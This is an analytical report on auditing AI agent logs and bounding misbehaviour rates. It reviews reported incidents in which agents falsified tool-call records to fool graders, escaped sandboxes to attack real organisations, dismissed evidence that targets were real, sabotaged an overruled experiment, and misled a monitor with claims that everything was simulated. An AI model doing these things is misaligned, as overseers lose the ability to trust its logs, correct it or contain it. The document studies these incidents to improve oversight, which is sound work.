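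Agents on the message board wanted to alter their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them and check that the task had been solved in the permitted way. OpenAI's set-up included no such check. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), METR found clear evidence that an agent had falsified a tool call, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run.

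The 7% of transcripts were false only in part. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, such as a command that returned a different word from the one it should have printed. METR also looked for subtler falsification and for agents that had used the method to hide a large part of their work. It found neither but could not rule them out, because a successful forgery would be hard to see in the transcript.

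The true number of altered transcripts is probably somewhat higher, because researchers later found that the model METR used to search for falsified calls had missed several, including one by the agent that started the message board. Many more agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts than succeeded. At least 20% wrote about wanting to do so, or around 50% under a looser definition.

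These agents had gained control of part of the system that carried out their tool calls. The record could therefore accurately copy a false result, and a hash chain check would have passed. The agents' preparations were still visible in their transcripts, so an auditor could find the point after which a transcript was no longer reliable. Only a second log, written by a process outside the agents' control, could show what ran after that point.

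Some agents also aimed to remove earlier entries from their transcripts. METR saw no successful attempt during the period it investigated, which ended on 13 July. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had been reset, and an unknown share of transcripts ended too early. A gap in a transcript therefore doesn't prove that the agent deleted something.

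#### Two accounts that don't quite agree

OpenAI also says that models have tried to erase or alter their records, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR saw altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. METR also guesses that if OpenAI had used a scorer, the scorer would have read transcripts like these.

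OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a separate record, or OpenAI may not count a small test as affecting the log. Neither organisation could respond fully to the other's account before publishing. METR's findings partly informed OpenAI's report, but METR did not see that report in advance. METR's claim has more published support because it includes a count and an example. An auditor should therefore not assume that OpenAI's transcripts from these runs are accurate throughout.

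OpenAI and METR both found that the agents were trying to deceive automated graders. OpenAI saw little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and METR saw none in the cases it examined. Whom the agents meant to deceive matters for judging their motives, but a false entry meant for a grader could mislead a person just as easily.

### What outside investigators could check

METR's report is much more independent than a company's account of itself, but OpenAI set important limits on the investigation:

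| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three people on site for a total of six days, over three visits | Time to read most of the transcripts themselves |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the transcripts from 7 July onwards | The events in May, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| Records | Messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; they had to request data |
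| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with higher usage limits | The internal model behind most of the attack |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the terms of the investigation | Control over other non-public details, which OpenAI could remove |

For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, including those of any agent whose transcript mentioned the message board. METR says it revised its report substantially as a result.

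To check how much was still missing, METR took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimates that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that their transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. This test is useful for any log review because it measures one record's coverage against another.

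The test can't detect activity that is missing from both records. OpenAI says it took the compromised Artifactory deployment offline in July and kept its storage. But METR says the move to a fresh deployment erased the messages on the earlier board. METR's investigators saw only one transcript from before the move. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that hosted it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed much, but could not rule it out.

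#### AI agents as investigators

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for much of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI but took no payment.

The results needed a lot of checking. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

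METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. METR also says it couldn't have done the investigation in the available time without AI. The broad findings are more reliable than the details, because the number of agents and messages comes from counting records, while many of the accounts of what particular agents did depend on a model's summary that nobody could fully check.

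METR also discloses that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage others from inviting investigators after an incident. It acknowledges that these incentives influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four break-ins. The agreement, announced in September, runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. On paper, these terms avoid two of the main limits on the OpenAI investigation, the short visits and the fixed dates.

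### Which limits failed, and who noticed

The published accounts of three of these cases are detailed enough to compare directly:

| Case | Limit that was missing | Limit that existed but failed | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four break-ins | A working network block, and a list of permitted targets | None; the prompt only stated that there was no internet access | Anthropic, when it searched old transcripts | About three to four months for the earliest of the first three; about seven months for the fourth |
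| False police tip | A rule against submitting forms | None; the instructions prohibited other actions | The website's spam filter, then Anthropic | 72 days before Anthropic found it |
| Hugging Face break-in | Separation between agents that used the same package service | The block on internet access, which agents bypassed through that service | OpenAI staff saw the message board in May; Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Nine days from the start of the break-in until OpenAI connected it to its agents |

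The failures need different remedies. At Anthropic, the network block everyone relied on did not exist, so the basic remedy is to check that the block is in place. OpenAI had a block, but the agents got around it through a package service they needed. Checking that the containers had no direct connection would not have revealed that weakness. OpenAI would have had to examine everything the package service could do and assume that it contained undiscovered flaws.

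The companies' own live monitoring stopped none of the break-ins. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package about an hour after Mythos 5 published it, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Anthropic's internal research model stopped by itself. But relying on the victims to notice would be risky. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had detected anything.

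The delays also depended on when somebody decided to look. Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting its search, although the transcripts had been available for months. It started searching because another company had disclosed a break-in, and without that disclosure the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. With regular searches, the delay would depend on a schedule instead of on another company's disclosure.

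Anthropic lists the precautions that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely: testing every route to the internet before a run, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The first two would be simple for the code-repair prototype. Before each run, the operator could try to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox and refuse to start if the attempt succeeds. The prototype never legitimately needs the network, so any connection could stop the run immediately, before anyone decides whether the alert is serious.

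## Can a log show why an agent overstepped?

Anthropic took one day to find the first three break-ins in its transcripts. It needed more time to explain why its models had attacked real organisations, and it changed its explanation within six weeks.

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to attack something, and their prompts said they had no internet access. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a model couldn't conclude that a target was real just because it looked real. Two of the three models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. On this account, the models attacked real systems because a configuration error had given them a false belief.

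In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It now also blamed the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to try to solve the task even when this could cause harm).

The reason an agent overstepped affects the remedy. If the model was honestly mistaken, a working network block and a clearer prompt may be enough. If it explains away evidence that it should stop, it may do the same on tasks with no configuration error. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead.

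### Four methods and their limits

Anthropic had the same transcripts of the first three incidents in July and September, but by September it had studied them in more ways:

| Method | What the investigators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Read the reasoning the model wrote out before each action | Models don't write down everything that influences them |
| Asking follow-up questions | Stop a copy of the run partway through and ask the model about its situation | The answers depend on how the investigators word the question |
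| Rerunning with edited evidence | Change something in the transcript, let the model continue from there, and see whether its actions change | The edits and simulated tool results may be unrealistic, and earlier misbehaviour in the transcript may influence the model |
| Examining internal activations | Use tools that translate the model's internal numerical states into words | The tools can invent things, and their output is hard to interpret |

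An auditor who has only a log can use only the first method, since the others require access to the model.

Anthropic says it trusts the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience with them. But both work only if the model can identify why it acted and reports it honestly, which is in doubt here. Reruns seem better suited to finding out what an action depended on, because they measure what the model does. They are also less affected by another weakness of the investigation, its reliance on language models to classify results. A classifier that is somewhat too strict or too lenient distorts every rate but has less effect on the difference between two rates.

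Suppose the code-repair prototype tries to change the expected date in a failing test and writes that the date is a typing error. To find out whether that belief explains the attempt, an auditor could do the following:

1. Copy the transcript up to the point just before the attempt.
2. Make three versions of it: one unchanged, one in which the project's notes confirm that the date is correct, and one in which the operator says not to touch the tests.
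3. Let the model continue many times from each version, in a sandbox.
4. Compare how often it tries to change the test.

If the attempts stop once the notes confirm the date, the model probably acted on its stated belief. If they continue at the same rate, the claim of a typing error was probably an excuse. If only the operator's instruction stops them, the model probably knew the date was correct but didn't treat the tests as off limits.

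This works only if the log contains everything the model saw, including any summaries of earlier messages. The auditor also needs the same model, which METR didn't have for most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Mythos 5 continued despite the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, could have recognised that the internet was real. It showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only about 1% of them that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

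Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions also changed over the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%. In another comparison, the rate rose from 13% to 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

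The reruns are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If belief in a simulation had caused those actions, weakening that belief should have made them less frequent.

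When a tool result contained an explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Its belief therefore had some influence on its actions, but only when it was nearly certain.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. In 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning referred to a simulation, its internal activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers that result inconclusive by itself.

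Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started, by adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This is a good argument for enforcing scope in the harness, which checks every call against the same grants, however late in the run it comes.

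### Opus 4.7 responded to signs about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it was attacking a real company. When Anthropic asked, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It had assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target.

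Anthropic reran part of the attack with different additions to the transcript:

| Addition | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system | Reruns in which it did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

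Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made much more difference than further evidence that the company was real, which made little. However, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the target or whether it had authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, Opus 4.7 always conceded that it did not cover one.

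The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 somewhat better than Mythos 5, since clear limits in the original prompt would probably have prevented the attack. Deleting a real company's records without checking was still reckless.

### One run can be a lucky outcome

The third case weakens an encouraging point in Anthropic's first account. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in many of the others, but Anthropic doesn't know how often. Although the transcript of the original run was accurate, it didn't show how easily the model could have continued.

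The research model stopped much more readily when Anthropic told it, in another set of reruns, that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In those reruns, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to abort eight times, but the harness's command for doing so didn't work. A working way to report an impossible task is easy to add to any harness, including the code-repair prototype's.

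### When a monitor accepts the model's reasons

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as investigators. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. The monitor classified the actions as allowed because the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

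Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not be a good solution, though. The same monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. It would be safer to check each run twice, with and without the reasoning, and have someone review the run if either check flags it, but this would probably produce more false alarms.

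Claude Code's auto mode never receives the agent's explanations, so it is less exposed to this problem. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because auto mode's instructions allow intended capture-the-flag activity.

### The recreated scenario

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic recreated their main features in simulation. The models received a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was outside the stated scope. Another model controlled the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severe if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

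Mythos 5 took a severe action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models' output had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but treated whoever it was dealing with as a bot or an actor.

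The recreation is a simulation, so the models were right that the system was fake. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that small details, such as messages that sound written by a language model, can reveal a simulation. A model that attacks a system it correctly believes to be fake hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

But Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion in the original incident, when it was false. A model that will attack a system it judges to be simulated is dangerous if it can't reliably distinguish simulated systems from real ones. The recreation is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than the newer models under these conditions, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often any of them would attack a real system.

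Anthropic also ran ordinary programming and data tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These tasks resemble code repair more than a hacking exercise does, so the behaviour isn't limited to models told to attack.

#### Looking for a cause in training

Transcripts of the incidents can't show where a tendency came from, so Anthropic also searched its training records. It found no single cause. One possible cause is that many training environments are simulations, which may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

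Anthropic had early versions of training environments that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. Its decision to leave them out of the final version of Mythos 5 probably contributed too. Employees had found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic suspected that the environments made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these environments scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

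### Siren: would a model leave if it could?

In November, Anthropic published a larger test of sandbox escape in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Models worked on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes. The sandboxes' flaws are easy to find because Siren tests whether a model will use them, not whether it can find them. Some tasks are impossible without leaving the sandbox. The prompts may urge the model to search thoroughly or stress urgency, but never give it permission to leave.

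Siren separates three behaviors: looking or trying to get outside, using what is there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The four newest models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6–1.6%. Misuse was much more common for Mythos 5.1 (12.7%) and Mythos 5 (25.8%). An audit that treated every crossing as equally serious would miss most of this difference.

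When the instructions described the sandbox and set six rules, the models reached outside it 68–96% less often. The rules prohibited actions such as using credentials unrelated to the task, and required the model to stop and report if it lacked something it needed. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the newest models given these instructions reached outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or less, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter.

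These results suggest that much of the newer models' overstepping happens because nobody has stated the limits, as with Opus 4.7. An operator should therefore state the scope in the prompt as well as enforce it in the harness. Any remaining attempts to overstep are then easier to interpret, because the agent was told the rule.

Anthropic warns that the Siren rates don't estimate how often models leave their sandboxes in real use. Mythos 5.1's results show how much depends on the test. It never tried to cross the boundary in the September programming scenarios, but it misused what it found in about one in eight Siren scenarios.

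### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes test logs harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that thinks its work is real.

Clubic reports that in Siren, the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The newer models also misused what they found less often. Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made them more careful or whether training produced both changes.

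Lynch and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated AI laboratory, where managers had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and only one other model did anything covert, in a single run. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it suspected a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. But sabotage was nearly as common in the runs without a written suspicion (4 of 8) as in those with one (7 of 12). Twenty runs are too few to tell whether suspicion had any effect.

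A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. O'Rahilly has pointed to other experiments at Anthropic in which Claude may have respected limits better when it believed a situation was real, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). If that holds generally, tests would exaggerate the risk. But it may not hold for other models, or for harms that a model expects testers to look for.

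A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. If a model suspects a test in a share *q* of runs, misbehaves at rate *a* in those runs and at rate *b* in the others, then the rate in the test is:

*m* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If *m* is 1% and *q* is 67%, *b* could be anywhere from zero, if all the misbehaviour happened in runs with suspicion, to about 3%, if it all happened in runs without suspicion. In ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, the misbehaviour rate for comparable tasks might be closer to *b* than to *m*.

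An auditor can try to estimate *b* from only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. These runs may not be representative, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting or the least realistic. Models also don't always write their suspicions down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found signs of unwritten suspicion in about 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts from behavioural tests. If the true *q* in the example were 90%, *b* could be as high as 10%.

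The operator of the code-repair prototype could make tests harder to recognise by building them from real repairs in its own logs. The repository, request and failing test would then be real, and the operator would need to change only the detail under study, such as whether the prototype can write to the test file.

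## What does a log without violations show about safety?

Suppose the team runs the code-repair prototype on 300 real repairs, searches every log and finds no violation. This shows only that the search found no attempt of the kinds it looked for in those 300 recorded runs, with those three grants and those tasks. Calling the prototype safe is a much broader claim, because it also covers future runs, and often other tasks, wider grants or a newer model.

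### How many attempts could 300 clean runs leave room for?

Assume at first that the search finds every violation. If the prototype makes an attempt in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean log even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, there is a simple approximation:

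*p*ₘₐₓ ≈ 3 / *n*

The true rate could be anywhere below this bound, including zero. In the earlier example, 20 of 100,000 runs contained a violation. A prototype with that rate would complete 300 runs without a violation about 94% of the time, so a clean log of this length barely distinguishes it from a prototype that never commits one.

Real searches miss things. If the search has a sensitivity of *s*, it finds an attempt in only a share *sp* of the runs, and the bound becomes:

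*p*ₘₐₓ ≈ 3 / (*sn*)

With a sensitivity of 60%, 300 clean runs give 3/180, or about 1.7%. The last column below applies each bound to 100,000 later runs:

| Clean runs | Sensitivity | Upper bound | Later runs that could contain an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 60% | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| 300 | 20% | 5.0% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 0.17% | 170 |
| 30,000 | 60% | 0.017% | 17 |

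The team would need 500,000 clean runs to bring the last column down to one run, which is five times the number of runs it wants to predict. Whether 1,700 attempts would be a problem depends on what the agent can reach. Many of the prototype's attempts would end in refusals.

### Independent runs and similar tasks

Three hundred runs can contain much less information than 300 independent observations. Suppose the team ran 30 repairs ten times each. If the repair alone determines whether the prototype oversteps, the team has really made 30 observations, and the bound is about 10% even with a perfect search. In less extreme cases, a standard correction gives a rough effective number of runs:

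*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per repair and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same repair. With ten runs per repair and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give as much information as about 55 independent runs, so the bound is 5.5%.

Real violations have clustered. The four Claude Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's incidents were all attempts at the same evaluation, and all attacked the same company. Agents that leave each other messages, as OpenAI's did, more directly break the assumption that runs are independent.

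The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble the recorded ones, which may not be true of a new model. OpenAI found that its earlier models usually gave up when they hit a sandbox restriction, whereas its long-running model spent an hour in one evaluation finding a way past it. This would have been hard to predict from the earlier models' clean logs. The team should therefore start a new count whenever it changes the model, the grants or the kind of repair. It should also choose the number of runs in advance, because almost any log contains a long clean stretch that someone could pick out afterwards.

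### Measuring sensitivity with planted violations

The bound is only as good as the figure for sensitivity, which the team can estimate by planting violations:

1. List the kinds of violation that the search should find.
2. Have someone outside the review team create examples of each.
3. Mix them with ordinary runs, without telling the reviewers which are which.
4. Carry out the whole search, including the human review, and count the examples that end with the right verdict.
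5. Remove the planted runs before counting real violations.

Replacing the model with a script that makes forbidden calls in a sandbox tests both whether the harness records the calls and whether the search finds them. This is better than adding violations to copies of old logs, which is easy but tests only the search. The test has to include the human review because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a real violation lowers the sensitivity as much as a rule that misses it.

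Suppose 50 planted violations gave these results:

| Planted violation | Planted | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that would change a test file | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| A connection attempt by code inside a test run | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| A fake repair that gives the right answer only for the tested date | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The overall figure depends on the mix the team planted. If the prototype's real attempts are mostly fake repairs, the relevant sensitivity is 20%, and the bound after 300 clean runs is 5%. A separate bound for each kind of attempt would be more informative.

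Fifty examples are also a small sample. Finding 30 of them is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 45% to 74%, and at 45% the bound is 2.2%. Finding 120 out of 200 would narrow the range to about 53–67%. Some examples should include reasoning that excuses the violation, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

Companies have begun to test their monitors in similar ways. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and OpenAI also uses synthetic transcripts. OpenAI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, partly because it had tuned the monitors' instructions for Sol. It gave no detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound from its clean runs.

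OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face break-in. Its current system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, this doesn't establish that the system would catch every similar incident in time. A search that finds only one violation in 20 would still pass a single test 5% of the time. The system also flagged a real escape in September within 15 minutes, which is better evidence because OpenAI didn't stage it. But a list of detected escapes doesn't show how many a monitor has missed.

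#### Sampling what the search passed over

A second method is to re-examine a random sample of the activity that the search did not flag. In OpenAI's system, small classifiers first check the model's internal activity, and a more thorough reviewer then receives everything they flag plus a random 5% of the rest. NDTV Profit reports that frontier training runs and internal use of the coding agent Codex go straight to this reviewer.

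Each missed violation has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so finding one suggests that about 20 were missed in total. If the sample contains none, as many as 58 could still have been missed, by the same 95% standard as before. Unlike planting, this method can find kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant, but only if the second reviewer recognises them.

#### When an agent learns to pass the search

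Searching a log for violations gives weaker evidence of safety if developers also use the search to train the agent. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning. A log could then show fewer violations because the search had become worse at finding them. OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor, to avoid teaching models to hide misbehavior.

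The team behind the code-repair prototype could make a milder version of this mistake by adjusting its instructions until the search finds nothing. The team would do better to reserve a second search, with different rules and a different model, for the final count.

### Four gaps behind a clean log

Better estimates of sensitivity cannot fix a log that covers the wrong activity, or tasks that never put the agent to the test.

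#### Runs and channels outside the log

The harness log does not record what the repaired code does during a test, such as trying to open a connection. Whole runs can also be missing, like the transcripts that Anthropic's first search left out.

Monitoring has had similar gaps. The July incident at OpenAI began in cybersecurity evaluations where the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't switched on, so the absence of alerts was not evidence of good behaviour. METR and Redwood Research later tested the version of the monitoring system in use up to 21 July and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered between May and July may have gone unreviewed. Their study was a pilot, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

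If the prototype's search overlooked a representative 10% of activity, its overall sensitivity would fall from 60% to 54%, and the bound would rise only to about 1.9%. But if the attempts were concentrated in that 10%, the bound would be meaningless. As a simple precaution, the harness can make one forbidden call at the start of each run and confirm that the refusal reaches the log. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports similar advice from three US agencies, the standards body NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They recommend checking that monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

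#### Harm through permitted actions

The prototype could write a patch that fixes the date function but introduces a security flaw. Reading the file, writing to the output folder and running the tests are all permitted, so the log would contain no violation. Harm also occurred without a forbidden call when files left Claude Cowork through an approved address.

An agent can turn off monitoring without bad intent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as also applying to monitoring notifications.

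Checking the patches themselves would help more here than further log analysis. Reviewers who don't know which patches passed the search could examine a sample closely for security flaws. The review would give its own upper bound on the rate of flawed patches, based on how many patches were reviewed and what share of planted flaws the reviewers found.

#### Tasks with no reason to overstep

Most repairs may give the prototype no reason to leave its scope, because fixing the function is also the easiest way to pass the test. Suppose only ten of the 300 repairs were different, for example because the test itself contained an error that the prototype wasn't allowed to correct. For tasks like those, the team has ten clean runs. The bound is then about 26% with a perfect search, and about 43% with a sensitivity of 60%. (The shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate for such small numbers, so these figures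 use the full formula.)

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models' later break-ins. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added such tests but expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

Another agent can search for such tasks. OpenAI gives auditor agents considerable computing power to change a task, see how the model responds and adapt the next attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This is a good way to discover that a problem exists, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the auditors deliberately look for failures.

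Operators can also add temptation to ordinary work. The US agencies suggest placing canaries, decoys that trigger an alarm, to detect agents outside their intended bounds. For the prototype, a canary could be a fake password in a settings file that no repair requires. Any use of the password would be strong evidence of a violation and would appear outside the harness log. If the prototype opened the file but never used the password, it might have had an innocent reason.

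#### Capabilities that stayed off

The prototype has never had network access, so its log cannot show what it would do with that access. A refused request for a web page is some evidence of what it might try. The absence of such requests is weak evidence of restraint, since the lack of a tool for fetching pages may explain why the model never asked. OpenAI acknowledges that its own safeguards similarly limit what it can learn about how models would behave without them.

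Turning capabilities off by default reduces both the harm an agent can do and the evidence about what it would do with more freedom. For example, 300 clean runs without network access give an operator almost no support for granting it.

### Granting capabilities in stages

The best answer to this problem is to grant the capability in stages and audit each one. Suppose the team wants the prototype to install missing packages by itself:

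| Stage | What the prototype may do | What the audit checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for a package; the harness refuses and logs the request | How often it asks, and whether the repair needs the package |
| 2 | Send requests to a dummy server that supplies harmless stand-ins | Whether it asks for anything else, or sends out data with a request |
| 3 | Download approved packages from the mirror, with a person checking each request | How its behaviour changes when the packages are real |
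| 4 | Download approved packages without individual checks | Whether the later logs still match those from stage 3 |

After each stage, the team can calculate a new bound and decide whether it could tolerate that many attempts in the next stage. The bound doesn't strictly apply there because the grants have changed, so each stage should begin with few runs and a grant that is easy to withdraw. Stage 2 is the safest way to observe requests, but Stage 3 is still necessary because the prototype might recognise Stage 2's dummy server and behave differently.

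OpenAI follows a similar order on a much larger scale. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing models during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once staff use them internally, and adding protections against large-scale misuse before releasing them outside the company.

OpenAI reported several weeks without serious circumvention by its long-running model, but it published neither the number of runs nor the monitor's sensitivity, so the report does not establish an upper bound on the rate of circumvention. There may also have been lesser violations, because the report covers only "serious" ones. OpenAI had already classed as low severity a replay in which the model probed other employees' machines without a good reason.

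Staging works best when the first violations are likely to be small and reversible. It is a poor way to learn about an action that could do great damage the first time, and it offers limited protection against an agent that behaves well in order to gain more access. In both cases, the operator needs limits that hold whatever the agent intends.

### Cannot do harm, or would not?

An operator can argue that the prototype is safe because its limits prevent it from doing serious harm. A different argument is that the prototype wouldn't do harm even if it could. The same log entry can support one of these arguments and weaken the other:

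| Evidence | Bearing on "it cannot do harm" | Bearing on "it would not do harm" |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts found | Very little, because nothing tested the limits | Some, if the tasks gave it a reason to overstep and the search was sensitive |
| Many attempts, all refused | Supports it for those kinds of attempt | Counts against it, unless they were innocent mistakes |
| Planted connection attempts, all blocked | Supports it | None, because a script made them |
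| A forbidden action that succeeded | Counts against it | Usually counts against it |
| A reachable password left unused | None | Supports it, if using the password would have helped |

A clean log is therefore mainly evidence about what the agent would do. To show what it cannot do, the team needs to test the limits directly and work out the agent's effective reach. For the code-repair prototype, this makes a stronger safety argument than a clean log, because the limits are few and simple to test. The argument has to cover the patch separately, since the patch leaves the sandbox by design.

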